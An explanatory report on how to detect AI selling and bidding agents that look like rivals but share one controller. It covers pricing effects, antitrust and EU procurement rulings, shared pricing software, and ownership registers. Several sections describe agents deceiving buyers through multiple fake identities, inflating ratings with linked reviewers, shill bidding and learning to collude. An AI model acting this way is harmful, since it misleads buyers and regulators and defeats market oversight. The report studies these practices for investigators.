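# Detecting commonly controlled AI agents that appear to compete in automated markets

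## What common control of AI agents means and why it matters

Common control of AI agents means that one person or firm decides for two or more agents that appear in a market as separate parties, and gains from their joint result. Suppose six AI agents sell the same kitchen scale in an online marketplace. Each has its own shop name and customer ratings, and changes its price several times a day. One firm runs shops A, B and C, while three unconnected firms run D, E and F, so a shopper who sees six rivals is choosing among four sellers.

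Common control affects prices. Suppose shop A raises its price and loses ten customers, who spread evenly over the other five shops. An independent owner of A would lose all ten sales. A firm that controls A, B and C would lose only six, because four of the ten customers would buy from B or C. The price rise costs this firm less than it would cost an independent seller, so the firm has reason to raise the price further. It can do this without an agreement with a competitor, so an investigator who looks for one will find nothing. The shop pages may not name the firm either.

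### Agents, operators, developers and market identities

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an AI agent as a program that runs in a loop of planning how to make progress on a task, acting through its tools and observing the outcome. In the agents they study, a large language model does the planning. Rule-based automation, such as a simple repricing program, can run the same kind of loop without a language model.

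An agent's operator is the person or firm that deploys it, sets its goal and takes its profit or loss. The developer is the firm that makes the model or pricing software the agent runs on. A market identity is the account, wallet or name the agent uses in the market.

All six shops could run on one developer's model while four operators genuinely compete. One operator could also run A on one developer's model and B on another's. A single agent can trade under several identities at once, so counting shop names or programs doesn't show how many parties are making decisions. Researchers call multiple market identities Sybil identities when one party creates them and presents them as separate parties. According to Reid and colleagues, an operator can use them to appear to be many independent decision-makers and so evade competition enforcement and reputation systems.

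### Five explanations for agents that behave alike

Suppose A, B and C all raise their prices by five per cent on the same evening. Common control would explain this, but there are four other possible explanations, and each would leave a different pattern in the data.

- Common response to public information: the wholesale price rose and each agent reacted to it. The likeness should disappear once an analyst removes everything that costs, demand and other public facts explain.
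- Shared model: different operators run their agents on the same underlying AI model. Some likeness should remain after that removal, and it should follow the model whoever the operator is.
- Tacit collusion: separate operators keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Prices should stay high because each agent expects its rivals to answer a price cut, and each agent's conduct should make sense for its own operator's profit.
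- Explicit collusion: separate operators agree on prices. There should be contact between them, and prices should change when the agreement starts or breaks down.
- Common control: one operator decides for all three shops. One shop may give up profit when another gains more by it, and the proceeds should end up in the same hands.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more closely agents' bids move together when the agents share a model. The researchers gave twenty language models from nineteen developers three different sets of instructions each, and had the resulting sixty agents bid in a simulated auction. They then removed the part of each bid that the visible features of an order could explain and measured the correlation between what remained of different agents' bids. This residual correlation was +0.0001 between agents on different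 models and +0.053 between agents on the same model, with a 95% interval from 0.030 to 0.078. The effect of a shared model was therefore small but above zero on average, and it did not hold for every developer, ranging from −0.05 to +0.17.

High prices are weak evidence of common control, because independent agents can also arrive at them. Xu and colleagues cite 2020 work by Calvano and others, in which independent agents that learned by trial and error settled on prices above the competitive level, and later studies that found the same with language models. Independent agents do not always keep prices high, however. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market of five competing firms and compared three language models as sellers. With Gemini 3 Flash, firms undercut one another until 87% of them went bankrupt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firms went bankrupt and prices held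 at nearly twice the unit cost, though overheads left thin margins. An investigator who saw only those stable, high prices might wrongly suspect that the firms had a single owner.

Explicit collusion has the best-documented cases. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) recounts how two sellers of posters on Amazon's British site, Trod and GB Eye, agreed not to undercut each other, put the agreement into effect with repricing software and stayed in contact while it ran. The UK competition authority found an infringement in 2016. The firm sorts collusion by AI agents into four types:

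- people use agents to carry out a cartel they have already formed;
- competitors hand their decisions to similar algorithms or a common pool of data;
- each competitor instructs its own agent to watch and answer the others;
- agents learn to collude without any instruction to do so.

All four types require competitors with separate interests. Shops A, B and C have the same owner, so they can't collude with each other. The law therefore treats one firm with several agents as a different case.

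Several of the explanations can be true at once. A, B and C might share an operator and a model and also react to the same wholesale price. Proof that they run on one model therefore does not show whether they share an operator.

### What hidden common control does to a market

Counting each market identity as a separate firm understates concentration when some share a controller. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares, which runs from near 0 in a market of many small firms to 1 in a monopoly. If the six shops have equal sales, the index is 6 × (1/6)² = 0.167. Counting A, B and C as one seller with half the market doubles it to (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 0.333, with no change in prices or sales.

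Xu and colleagues found a larger jump in a real market, the auction in which specialised firms compete to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. The index was 0.0655 across 40 bidding identities, about what fifteen firms of equal size would produce. It rose to 0.2277, equivalent to between four and five equal firms, when the researchers grouped the identities into 23 operators. The data cover a single day, and the shares measure how often each bidder held the leading bid rather than its sales. The operator labels cover only bidders that had won at least once, so further links may be missing.

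Buyers get less choice than they appear to have. A shopper who compares A, B and C has compared three prices that one firm set. The harm grows when the operator also deceives buyers. In a second simulation by Karten and colleagues, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over fifty rounds, and one deceptive operator ran up to nine of the sellers. Each of its identities sold poor cars as better ones and had its own rating, which was the share of favourable votes among the last ten. When an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the operator replaced that identity with a new one rated 0.8.

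With three such identities, the deceptive operator took less than 5% of revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17%, depending on which model the buyers ran on. That share is modest for an operator running three quarters of the sellers, because buyers grew wary and passed on many listings. Bids fell from about ten a round to six. Some of that drop comes from the design, since nine deceptive sellers leave only three honest ones to buy from. Each setting also had only three runs. Still, the result suggests that the deception harms honest trade as well as the buyers who pay for bad cars.

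In auctions, the harm comes from sham bids. Suppose the winner pays the second-highest bid and the two genuine bids are 100 and 60, so the price is 60. If the seller adds a fake bid of 90, the winner pays 90. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) traces this practice, known as shill bidding, back to in-person auctions and notes that internet auctions are especially exposed because bidders' identities are hard to verify. Buyers can also profit from posing as several bidders.

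A seller also loses money when bids that look independent are not. Xu and colleagues give a simple case in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid, and each of two bidders is equally likely to bid anything between 0 and 1. The winning bid averages 2/3 if the two bid independently, but 1/2, a quarter less, if they always bid the same amount. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so the loss shows up only when someone compares the two bidders' records.

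Common control can also inflate trading volume and reputation. If a firm's shop A buys from its shop B, the marketplace records a sale although the goods and money stay within the firm. If the firm's other identities then praise B, its rating rises even if B has no satisfied customers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined such ratings under ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording their reputations on blockchains. It traced reviewers' wallets to a common source of funds and recomputed each agent's score without the feedback it had flagged. It also found reviewers, or groups of reviewers with linked funding, that went through long lists of agents giving the same scores and tags.

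### When several identities are lawful and ordinary

Many operators run several identities for good reasons, and Xu and colleagues call the practice "lawful and common" in the auction they studied. The most familiar reason is to keep brands separate. An Amazon employee, replying to Seller_BE3xPpZWhTS9Z's *Question about multiple accounts* on the company's seller forum, said that sellers with a legitimate business need may operate more than one account and no longer have to ask for approval. Her examples included a parent company that wants a separate storefront for each brand and a manufacturer that makes products for two companies.

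In securities trading, one firm often runs several independent strategies with different aims. Their orders sometimes match by accident, and the firm trades with itself. FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, a rule of the body that oversees American brokers, generally treats such trades as genuine when they come from unrelated algorithms or from separate and distinct strategies. It requires firms to have procedures to prevent a pattern of self-trades from related algorithms. An operator may also split its money across accounts so that a fault in one agent cannot drain the other accounts.

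Finding that A, B and C have one operator therefore does not by itself establish wrongdoing. Much depends on whether the operator hid the link and whether buyers, auctioneers or regulators relied on the shops being separate.

### Why AI agents make the problem larger

Sellers posed as several people long before AI agents existed, but somebody had to open each account, answer customers and keep the personas' stories consistent. Now an operator can copy an agent "at near-zero marginal cost" (*Toward Web 4.0*, 2026). Some online systems use methods such as biometric proofs to check that each account belongs to a different human, but these do not work for agents because agents have no bodies.

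Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, opened in January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by security researchers at Wiz who discovered that the site's database was open to outsiders, found 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site didn't limit the rate of registration, so anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop. It had a rule of one agent per human, but The Decoder reported on researchers who found the rule trivial to get around. Moltbook is not a market, so these figures show how easy it can be to create identities but don't estimate how many sellers anywhere share an operator.

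The average of 88 probably describes very few owners. Gal Nagli of Wiz said in a post quoted by NDTV that his own agent had registered 500,000 users. If all of those are in the total, one person's test makes up a third of it, and the other owners average about 59 agents each. The number of owners is also uncertain because it is a count of accounts, and one person could have several. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) separately identified 18,651 owner accounts and found that 30.9% of them had no followers, which suggests that people created many of them for Moltbook.

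Most of the registered agents also left little trace. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied a nine-day archive of the site's activity and counted 27,269 agents, less than 2% of Wiz's total. They found that 13.7% of these agents showed signs consistent with a shared owner, such as similar names, matching hours of activity or duplicate posts. The largest single operation had posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. *The Moltbook Illusion*, which looked at names alone, placed 31.0% of 22,020 agents in groups with a common base name. That method surely groups some agents that have different owners. One of its largest groups consists of 125 agents with the base name "Gpt", which unrelated owners could easily have picked.

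An operator who uses numbered names and copied text has made little effort to hide. Language models make hiding easy, because a line or two of instructions is enough to give each identity its own way of writing. In the used-car simulation by Karten and colleagues, the deceptive operator gave each seller a different persona but offered the same poor goods through all of them. All twelve sellers in that market, honest and deceptive, ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so a buyer could not have learned who controlled which sellers by identifying the model.

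Agents already do business under identities of this kind. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that x402, a system agents use to pay for services, processed more than 160 million payments in the year before June 2026, and that by October more than 550,000 agent identities had been registered in blockchain-based markets. The number of operators who control those identities is unknown, and *Toward Web 4.0* finds no current standard that could guarantee two registered agents are distinct entities.

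## What has to be shown when there is no agreement to find

An investigator who suspects that one operator runs both shop A and shop B must decide early which charge the evidence is meant to support. A cartel charge requires an agreement between two independent parties, so proof of common control defeats it. The same proof may show that a bidder lied about its independence, or that a seller holds more of the market than it appears to.

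### Why a cartel takes two parties

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American cartel law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Its EU counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. As quoted in a 2021 European Commission notice on collusion in public procurement, Article 101 forbids agreements between undertakings (the EU term for businesses), decisions by their associations, and concerted practices, meaning coordination that stops short of an agreement. A business acting alone cannot do any of these things.

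In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why American law draws the line there. When rivals combine, the market loses independent decision-makers, and economic power that served separate interests suddenly serves a common one. Coordination inside a firm is as likely to be an effort to compete as an effort to stifle competition. If judges reviewed everything a single firm did for reasonableness, firms would compete less vigorously. Congress therefore left single firms to Section 2 of the Act, which applies only when a firm monopolises a market or threatens to.

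Copperweld had bought Regal, a steel tube maker, and placed it in a wholly owned subsidiary. When a former Regal officer set up a competing business, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the company that was to supply his tubing mill, and the supplier pulled out. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and awarded about $2.5 million, which the court tripled under antitrust law. The judge had told the jurors to consider whether the two companies had separate managers, offices, records, bank accounts and clients.

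The Supreme Court reversed, five to three, holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1. It compared them to a team of horses with one driver. How closely the parent supervises the subsidiary makes no difference, because the parent can take full control whenever the subsidiary stops serving its interests.

This reasoning applies easily to agents, which, unlike Regal, are not even companies in their own right. An operator might give A, B and C separate accounts and different models, forbid them to exchange information, and let each set its own prices for months. If the operator owns all three shops and can overrule any agent, there is still only one decision-maker.

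The fact that the shops pose as rivals doesn't support a cartel charge either. The pretense may deceive a buyer, but the shops still count as one firm, so they can't conspire with each other. In 1951 the Court held two subsidiaries of the distiller Seagram liable for jointly refusing to supply a wholesaler, and called its rule "especially applicable" to affiliates that present themselves as competitors. *Copperweld* later overruled the Court's earlier decisions to the extent that they conflicted with its new holding.

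The Court admitted that this leaves a gap, because one firm with the market power of two can restrain trade just as much as the two could by agreement. The majority doubted that the gap was large, since other laws cover buying a competitor, monopolisation and unfair methods of competition. But those laws may not fit hidden common control of agents well. If one firm opened shops A, B and C itself, it never bought a competitor, and half the sales of kitchen scales may not amount to a monopoly. That would leave mainly the laws against unfair competition and deception.

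*Copperweld* covers only complete ownership. The Court declined to say when a parent might conspire with a company it partly owns. An operator that holds 60% of the firm behind shop B therefore can't rely on the ruling alone. The investigator needs to know the size of the stake and who can actually overrule the agent.

In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a body that looked like one company contained many decision-makers. The league's teams had marketed their names and logos through a joint company since 1963, and a hat maker challenged the arrangement. *American Needle Ten Years Later* (Lindsay, 2019) describes the case as the converse of the earlier ones, which had involved several companies acting as a single decision-maker. The test in both situations is whether an agreement "joins together independent centers of decisionmaking".

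The NFL teams failed to show that they were a single entity. According to Constantine Cannon's *American Needle Scores Touchdown Against NFL In Supreme Court*, each team was independently owned and managed, and to a hat maker, two teams are two possible suppliers of valuable trademarks. The teams' joint licensing was therefore open to challenge under Section 1, as the Congressional Research Service's *NFL, Member Teams Not a "Single Entity" Immune to Prosecution* notes. The Court did not find that the licensing broke the law.

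Suppose the unconnected owners of shops D, E and F set up a joint company that uses one agent to set prices for all three shops. Under *American Needle*, their arrangement can be a conspiracy even though a single program makes every decision, because the owners still have separate interests and would otherwise price separately.

### The single economic unit in Europe

EU law reaches a similar result through the concept of a single economic unit. Companies belong to one unit when one of them has decisive influence over the others, and Article 101 does not apply to arrangements among them. The *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona* (2017), which advised the EU's Court of Justice in a case about linked bidders, treats two subsidiaries of one parent as a single unit when the circumstances support a presumption that the parent has decisive influence over both.

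The opinion also quotes a Lithuanian statute that lists signs that companies belong to a group. These include common management together with boards that share at least half their members, a holding of at least a third of the capital or votes, and a duty to hand over profits. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, companies with such ties count as one in calculations of revenue and market share. This is a national rule for measuring size and doesn't define the EU's economic unit, but an investigator can look for the facts it lists.

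Suppose a town holds a tender, a formal competition for a contract, to run a bus route. Agent A bids €1.0 million. Agent B sees that figure and bids €1.1 million to make A's bid look cheap. If two firms run the agents and arranged these bids, they have rigged the bidding and formed a cartel. There is no cartel if one firm runs both agents, even though the bids, the agents' logs and the harm to the town may be identical.

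In a French case, companies in the Ovimpex group bid for contracts to supply food for charities between 2013 and 2016. They presented their bids as independent but had prepared them together. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, had fined such conduct for years, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that Article 101 does not apply to coordinated bids from one group. According to its *Responses to calls for tenders by subsidiaries of the same group*, the authority therefore dropped the charges, even though the companies had signed settlement proposals that set a range for their fines. It added that the conduct could still break procurement law, because it can mislead the public buyer, and that excluded rivals could sue for compensation.

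Common control can thus be a defence to one charge and the basis of another. A seller who bids against real buyers through a second identity may be committing fraud. A bidder who certifies that it set its price independently of all other bidders makes a false statement if it also wrote a competing bid. In securities markets, trades between accounts with the same owner can count as manipulation. Merger law applies if the operator of A bought B from an independent owner.

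Dominance law, which restricts what a firm with great market power may do, depends on the operator's combined market share. In the example of the six shops, the firm behind A, B and C has half of all sales. The EU courts ordinarily treat a share of 50% as evidence of dominance, while American courts have usually required a larger share to find a monopoly. A large share is lawful in itself, so an investigator must also show that the firm abused its position.

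### Two EU rulings on linked bidders

Procurement law deals most directly with one party appearing as several, because a public buyer needs bids that really differ. Two rulings of the Court of Justice set out what the law requires.

The first, *Ecoservice projektai* (C-531/16), began in 2015, when a waste management centre in the Lithuanian region of Šiauliai invited bids to collect household waste. The centre received four bids, two from subsidiaries of one company, Ecoservice. One subsidiary offered the lowest price, but the centre rejected its bid for failing a condition of the tender, and the subsidiary did not contest this. The other subsidiary won the contract. A losing bidder, VSA Vilnius, complained that the two subsidiaries had only pretended to compete.

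The pattern was suspicious because a group earns more if its cheap bid drops out and its more expensive one wins. The two subsidiaries also had the same board of directors. But the winner had volunteered a declaration that it was bidding independently. The waste centre said that everyone knew of the family connection, that the two bids differed in form and content, and that it had rejected the cheaper one on its own initiative. Two Lithuanian courts sided with VSA Vilnius. Lithuania's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether linked bidders must disclose their links without being asked, and what a buyer must do when it learns of them.

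Clyde & Co's *Are Related Tenderers "Stuffing The Ballot Box"?* (2018) summarises the answers:

- Linked bidders need not volunteer their links.
- The buyer can require disclosure by writing it into the terms of the tender.
- A buyer with evidence that casts doubt on the independence of the bids must check, and ask the bidders for more information.
- If the bids turn out not to be independent, the buyer may not award the contract to those bidders, because they would have an unfair advantage over the rest.

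Shared ownership is not enough for automatic exclusion, so an operator that does not disclose its links may have broken no rule, unless the buyer asked about them or another law required disclosure. The buyer can require disclosure by adding one sentence to the tender terms. Concealing the links can then be a breach, which is much easier to prove than a hidden influence on price.

Campos Sánchez-Bordona had taken a slightly more relaxed view of the buyer's duty. He thought a buyer may skip the questions if it already has enough information to conclude that the bids are separate. He also thought the separateness of the bids matters more than the independence of the bidders. This distinction is useful for agents because who controls the bidders and whether that control affected their bids can look like one question, but each needs its own evidence.

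The second ruling, *J. Sch. Omnibusunternehmen* (C-416/21), concerned a plainer case. In December 2019 the Bavarian district of Aichach-Friedberg invited bids for bus services. A trader, called J in the court papers, bid in his own name and also on behalf of K. Reisen, a bus company of which he was managing director and sole shareholder. The district excluded both bids because one person had made them.

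J and his company challenged the exclusion with the defence that had worked for the Ovimpex companies. They argued that they were one economic unit, so they could not have made an agreement to restrict competition. A procurement tribunal accepted this and ordered the district to reinstate the bids. It held that the law's list of reasons for exclusion was complete, and that the general duty to treat bidders equally could not be a basis for adding another.

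On appeal, the Bavarian Supreme Regional Court asked the Court of Justice about both points. De Bandt's *Point (d) of the first subparagraph of Article 57(4) of Directive 2014/24* reports the September 2022 ruling that the EU rule letting buyers exclude colluding bidders is wider than Article 101 but still requires a common intention between at least two different operators. J was behind both bids, so there was no agreement between different operators. However, the duty of equal treatment applies alongside the listed grounds for exclusion, and it can bar an award to bidders who form one economic unit and whose bids are not independent.

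The Bavarian court applied this in January 2023 and upheld the exclusion. According to Luther's *BayObLG implements the ECJ's landmark decision on parallel participation of bidders* (2023), linked companies must have the chance to show that they prepared their bids separately, but in this case nobody disputed that J had prepared both. Luther, which represented the winning rival, advises groups that want to enter several bids to set up barriers between their teams beforehand so that they can prove independence.

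Under these rulings, the charge depends on who controls the bids. If two firms control them, a buyer can rely on the collusion rule, which according to the Commission's notice requires only "sufficiently plausible indications" of an agreement. If one firm controls both bids, that rule doesn't apply, and the buyer has to show that the common control influenced them. A buyer who doesn't yet know how many firms are involved should investigate both possibilities.

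For AI agents, the barriers Luther recommends would mean separate instructions, separate memory and no access to each other's drafts, with logs to prove it. Those measures could show that neither agent saw the other's price, but they would not help much if the operator had told B to bid high from the start. The instructions to each agent are therefore at least as important as any messages between them.

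A later Court of Justice ruling concerned two companies in one Latvian insurance group that came first and second in a tender, after which the first withdrew. Latvian law required the buyer to stop the whole procedure. The Court found this excessive, Loyens & Loeff report, because the law assumed that the first bidder had withdrawn to help the second and allowed no proof to the contrary. The Court accepted that such withdrawals are a real danger. If A bids €100,000, B bids €120,000 and A withdraws, their common owner may collect €20,000 more for the same work.

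### When separate firms use one pricing supplier

A shared developer creates the opposite problem. Suppose shops D, E and F have different owners but all rent pricing software from one developer. The owners have never spoken to one another, but each shop sends in its sales figures every night and receives a recommended price every morning.

Lawyers analyse this as a possible hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The developer is the hub, its contracts with the shops are the spokes, and an understanding among the shops is the rim. American courts generally require a rim, because three contracts to buy software don't amount to an agreement among the three buyers on price. Courts can infer the rim from conduct. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court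 found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had talked to each other, because each knew that the chain had invited all of them to act together.

Under EU law, a customer's liability can also depend on what it knew. Lexgo's *Court of Justice rules on companies' liability for anti-competitive practices* describes the Latvian case *VM Remonts*, in which an outside contractor prepared bids for several competitors and adjusted them against one another. One of the companies said it had not known the contractor was doing this. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a company is liable for such a contractor's conduct if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the collusive aim and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. A shop that rents pricing software could face the same questions about what it knew of the developer's methods.

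The best-known American dispute involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave it confidential data on their leases, and that the software used this data to recommend rents to all of them. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. Its main terms were:

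- the software may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent;
- RealPage may train its models on such data only when it is at least twelve months old;
- the company must remove or redesign features that held back price cuts or aligned competitors' prices;
- a monitor checks that it complies.

The settlement lets competing landlords use the same software but restricts the flow of private data between them. It did not decide whether the earlier practice had been illegal.

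Some states have passed laws on shared pricing software. A California law in force since January 2026 defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. The definition isn't limited to private data, so it might cover an agent that only reads rivals' public prices, but using such an agent isn't an offence in itself. New York went further for housing in October 2025. It banned landlords from setting rents through software that coordinates them, if they know what the software does or recklessly ignore it. RealPage challenged that law in court the following month, arguing that it restricts speech.

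Those who see a common algorithm as delegated collusion argue that competitors can't do through a supplier what they may not do in person. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in 2017 that if "a guy named Bob" may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell each what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. On this view, the supplier replaces direct meetings between competitors, so the lack of contact among its customers is part of how the scheme works.

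The opposing view is that firms choose the same tool because it is good, just as they choose the same accounting software. A federal appeals court took this side in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), a case about Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other. The court held that the separate licences did not by themselves restrain competition among the hotels. The hotels remained free to reject the recommended prices, and the guests did not allege that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

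The two sides could agree about many cases once the facts were known. A shop that would profit from the software even if no rival used it has an ordinary reason to buy it. It is harder to explain why a shop would hand over its confidential prices and follow recommendations that lose it sales, unless it expected its rivals to do the same. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed a way to test whether firms adopted a tool independently or in concert. The argument for delegated collusion is strongest where the tool pools private data and the firms using it almost always follow its recommendations, and weak where several firms merely use the same general-purpose language model.

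If D, E and F turned out to have one owner, the data would never have left the firm and there would be no rim to find. An investigator therefore has to rule out common control before alleging a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

### The facts that each legal question requires

The table sets out the main questions and the evidence that bears on each. Details differ between countries.

| Legal question | Fact to be proved | Evidence that bears on it |
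|---|---|---|
| Did competitors form a cartel? | At least two independent operators agreed or coordinated | Separate owners and profits; contact between operators; price changes when contact starts or stops |
| Is there only one firm, so that cartel law does not apply? | One operator can decide for all the identities | Share ownership, voting rights, common directors, power to change each agent's instructions, destination of profits |
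| Must a public buyer reject linked bids? | The link influenced what the bids contained | Common author or signatory, shared drafts, agents' instructions and logs, barriers between teams |
| Did a bidder or seller deceive others about its independence? | It made a false statement, or concealed a link it had a duty to reveal | Tender terms, certificates, answers to the buyer's questions, proof of common control |
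| Did an operator manipulate trading? | It stood on both sides of the trades, with any intent the law requires | Account ownership, order records, strategy instructions |
| Does merger law apply? | The operator acquired control of a seller that was independent before | Date and terms of the purchase, ownership before and after, sales of both sellers |
| Did one firm abuse a dominant position? | The operator's identities together have market power, and it used that power unlawfully | Sales grouped by operator, barriers to entry, conduct that shut out rivals |
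| Did separate firms collude through a supplier? | Each joined a common plan, or knew of one and accepted it | Contracts, sales pitches, private data flows, how often customers follow recommendations |
| Did anyone break a common-algorithm law? | The tool meets the statute's definition, and the user or developer did what the statute forbids | Technical documents, data sources, list of users, signs of agreement or coercion |

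## Checking ownership records and agent registries

Before testing how shops A and B set their prices, an investigator should look for records of who runs them. A shop page may lead to a company, the company to its owners, and an account file to the person who can change the agent's instructions. Any of these records may be missing, out of date or false.

A search that finds no link means little unless the record would have shown one. Many American states, for instance, don't ask a new company for its owners' names, so a search of their registers will find no common owner whether or not A and B have one.

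### Company and beneficial-ownership registers

A company register usually gives a firm's legal name, address and directors, and in some countries its shareholders. If A and B share a director or an address, that suggests a link, though a shared address is weak evidence if it belongs to an agency that sets up companies for thousands of clients. The listed shareholder may be another company, which a third company owns.

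Governments created beneficial-ownership registers to identify the person at the end of such a chain. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) sets out the definition in the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation. A person is a beneficial owner if they hold at least 25% of a company's shares, votes or other ownership interest, counting holdings at every level of the structure. A person who controls the company by other means is also a beneficial owner, even if they own no shares. Control here means being able to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions. Companies must test for ownership and control in parallel, so they must still check for control after finding an owner.

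The control test applies well to hidden operators. Suppose the founder of shop A puts shop B in a cousin's name, writes the instructions for B's agent and collects B's profit as a consulting fee. The founder probably belongs in the register as a person who controls B. But B files its own entry, and the cousin may report being the sole owner. Even an honest entry can be out of date, because a company has 28 days to report a change.

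Access to the EU registers has narrowed since 2018, when the EU opened them to everyone. The Court of Justice struck down general public access in November 2022 because it violated the rights to privacy and data protection. Article 12 of a 2024 directive, the European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024), now gives access to people with a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering, the crimes that generate the money, or terrorist financing. They include:

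- journalists, academics and campaign groups whose work is connected with these subjects;
- people who are likely to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering;
- public buyers who are checking the bidders in a tender.

Journalists, civil society groups and public buyers can all see an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the type and size of their interest. Journalists and civil society groups can also see a description of the control structure and past owners, including those of companies dissolved in the previous five years. The directive doesn't guarantee public buyers access to this ownership history, which is valuable when an operator closes one shop after complaints and opens another.

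Someone who suspects hidden common control isn't clearly covered by the directive's list. A rival shop's interest is in fair competition, which the directive doesn't mention. A rival that suspects fraud may have a stronger case for access, because the proceeds of fraud may be laundered. Article 11, the European Union's *General rules regarding access to beneficial ownership registers* (2024), gives bodies such as money-laundering investigators, tax authorities and Europol direct access without alerting the company concerned, but it doesn't name competition authorities. They can usually order a company to disclose its owners, but doing so alerts the company.

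Practice varies by country. EU member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the access rules into national law. On 25 September, the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of them, including Germany, France and Spain, for missing the deadline or failing to report what they had done. They had two months to respond, until 25 November. Abbott Pugh's *Two months on* (2026), published that day, found that progress ranged from laws passed without a working access route to no new steps.

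Ireland, which received no notice, requires an application even from journalists. According to Mondaq's *Ireland Implements New Rules Regarding Third-Party Access To Beneficial Ownership Registers*, successful applicants receive a three-year certificate, and the rules provide for a decision within 12 working days. Dnews' *Greece Keeps Journalists Locked Out of Corporate Ownership Registry* reported in June 2026 that a private applicant in Greece needed a prosecutor's order. Belgium lets approved applicants see an owner's entry and its history but, according to ALTIUS's *Can Anyone Access The UBO Register?* (2026), withholds the share registers and agreements that companies upload as proof. Outsiders therefore can't check the entry against those documents.

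Campaigners want the registers reopened to the public. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) cites a 2018 case in which the organization's Czech branch, without needing an authority to start the search, used Slovakia's public register to discover that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company.

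The Court of Justice has extended its privacy reasoning to shareholder records. Latvia had published details of the shareholders of public limited companies online, where anyone could download them in bulk, and 17 minority shareholders objected. Mondaq's *Jautiva* reports that the Court ruled on 3 September 2026 that EU data protection law bars such unconditional access, partly because strangers could use the data to profile a person's wealth and investments. Bulk data would also be the most useful form for an investigator checking forty market identities, since one search could reveal every repeated name.

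American records offer less. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. FinCEN exempted American companies and individuals in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Congress had expected the requirement to cover 32 million companies. It now covers about 28,000 foreign ones, according to estimates in Davis Polk's *FinCEN eliminates beneficial ownership reporting requirements for U.S. companies and persons*, and these don't have to name their American owners. If shops A, B and C belong to three Delaware companies, or to three foreign companies with one American owner, FinCEN's records won't connect them.

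FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported. This covers anything it receives before 11 February 2027, and it doesn't plan to confirm each person's deletion, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons*. An authority with lawful access has reason to request the records before the deletion is complete. A private investigator loses no access, because the register was never public. A future administration could restore the reporting duty, but companies would then have to file again.

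Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule* lists FinCEN's reasons for the rule as privacy, burden and the availability of ownership information elsewhere. American banks, for example, must still identify the owners of their corporate customers. Their files can be excellent evidence, but an investigator usually needs a subpoena or similar power to get them. New York's own register covers only limited liability companies formed outside the United States.

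### Records in regulated markets

Futures and securities regulators keep better records of control because they limit how much one trader may hold and watch for people who trade with themselves. In American futures markets, brokers and clearing firms send ownership and control reports to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The reports cover accounts with large positions or heavy trading. Rules adopted in 2013 set the threshold for heavy trading at 50 contracts of one product in a day. The reports name each account's owner and its controller, defined as a natural person who actually directs the trading.

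The controller of an account must therefore be a person, not the AI agent that trades it. If the same person controls two accounts, the reports should show it. A firm can name a different employee for each account, but the owner's name would still connect them. The Commission's position limits also require traders to add together accounts that one person controls or in which one person holds at least 10%, with some exemptions. That threshold is much lower than the 25% used by most ownership registers. The reports are confidential, so a trader who suspects that two rivals are under common control can only report them to the Commission or the exchange.

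For shares and options, American regulators have the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks each order from entry to execution. Each customer has the same identifier at every broker, based on their tax number, so regulators can connect a person's accounts at two brokers even when neither broker knows about the other account. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped requiring brokers to report most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still see that two accounts belong to the same customer, but they may have to ask a broker who that customer is.

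Two companies have different tax numbers, so the audit trail records them as separate customers even if one person owns both. The link may still be visible, because anyone authorized to give trading instructions for an account also counts as a customer. If Maria Lopez can instruct both companies' brokers, her identifier should appear on both accounts. But it may not appear on either account if she instructs only the agents and has two employees deal with the brokers.

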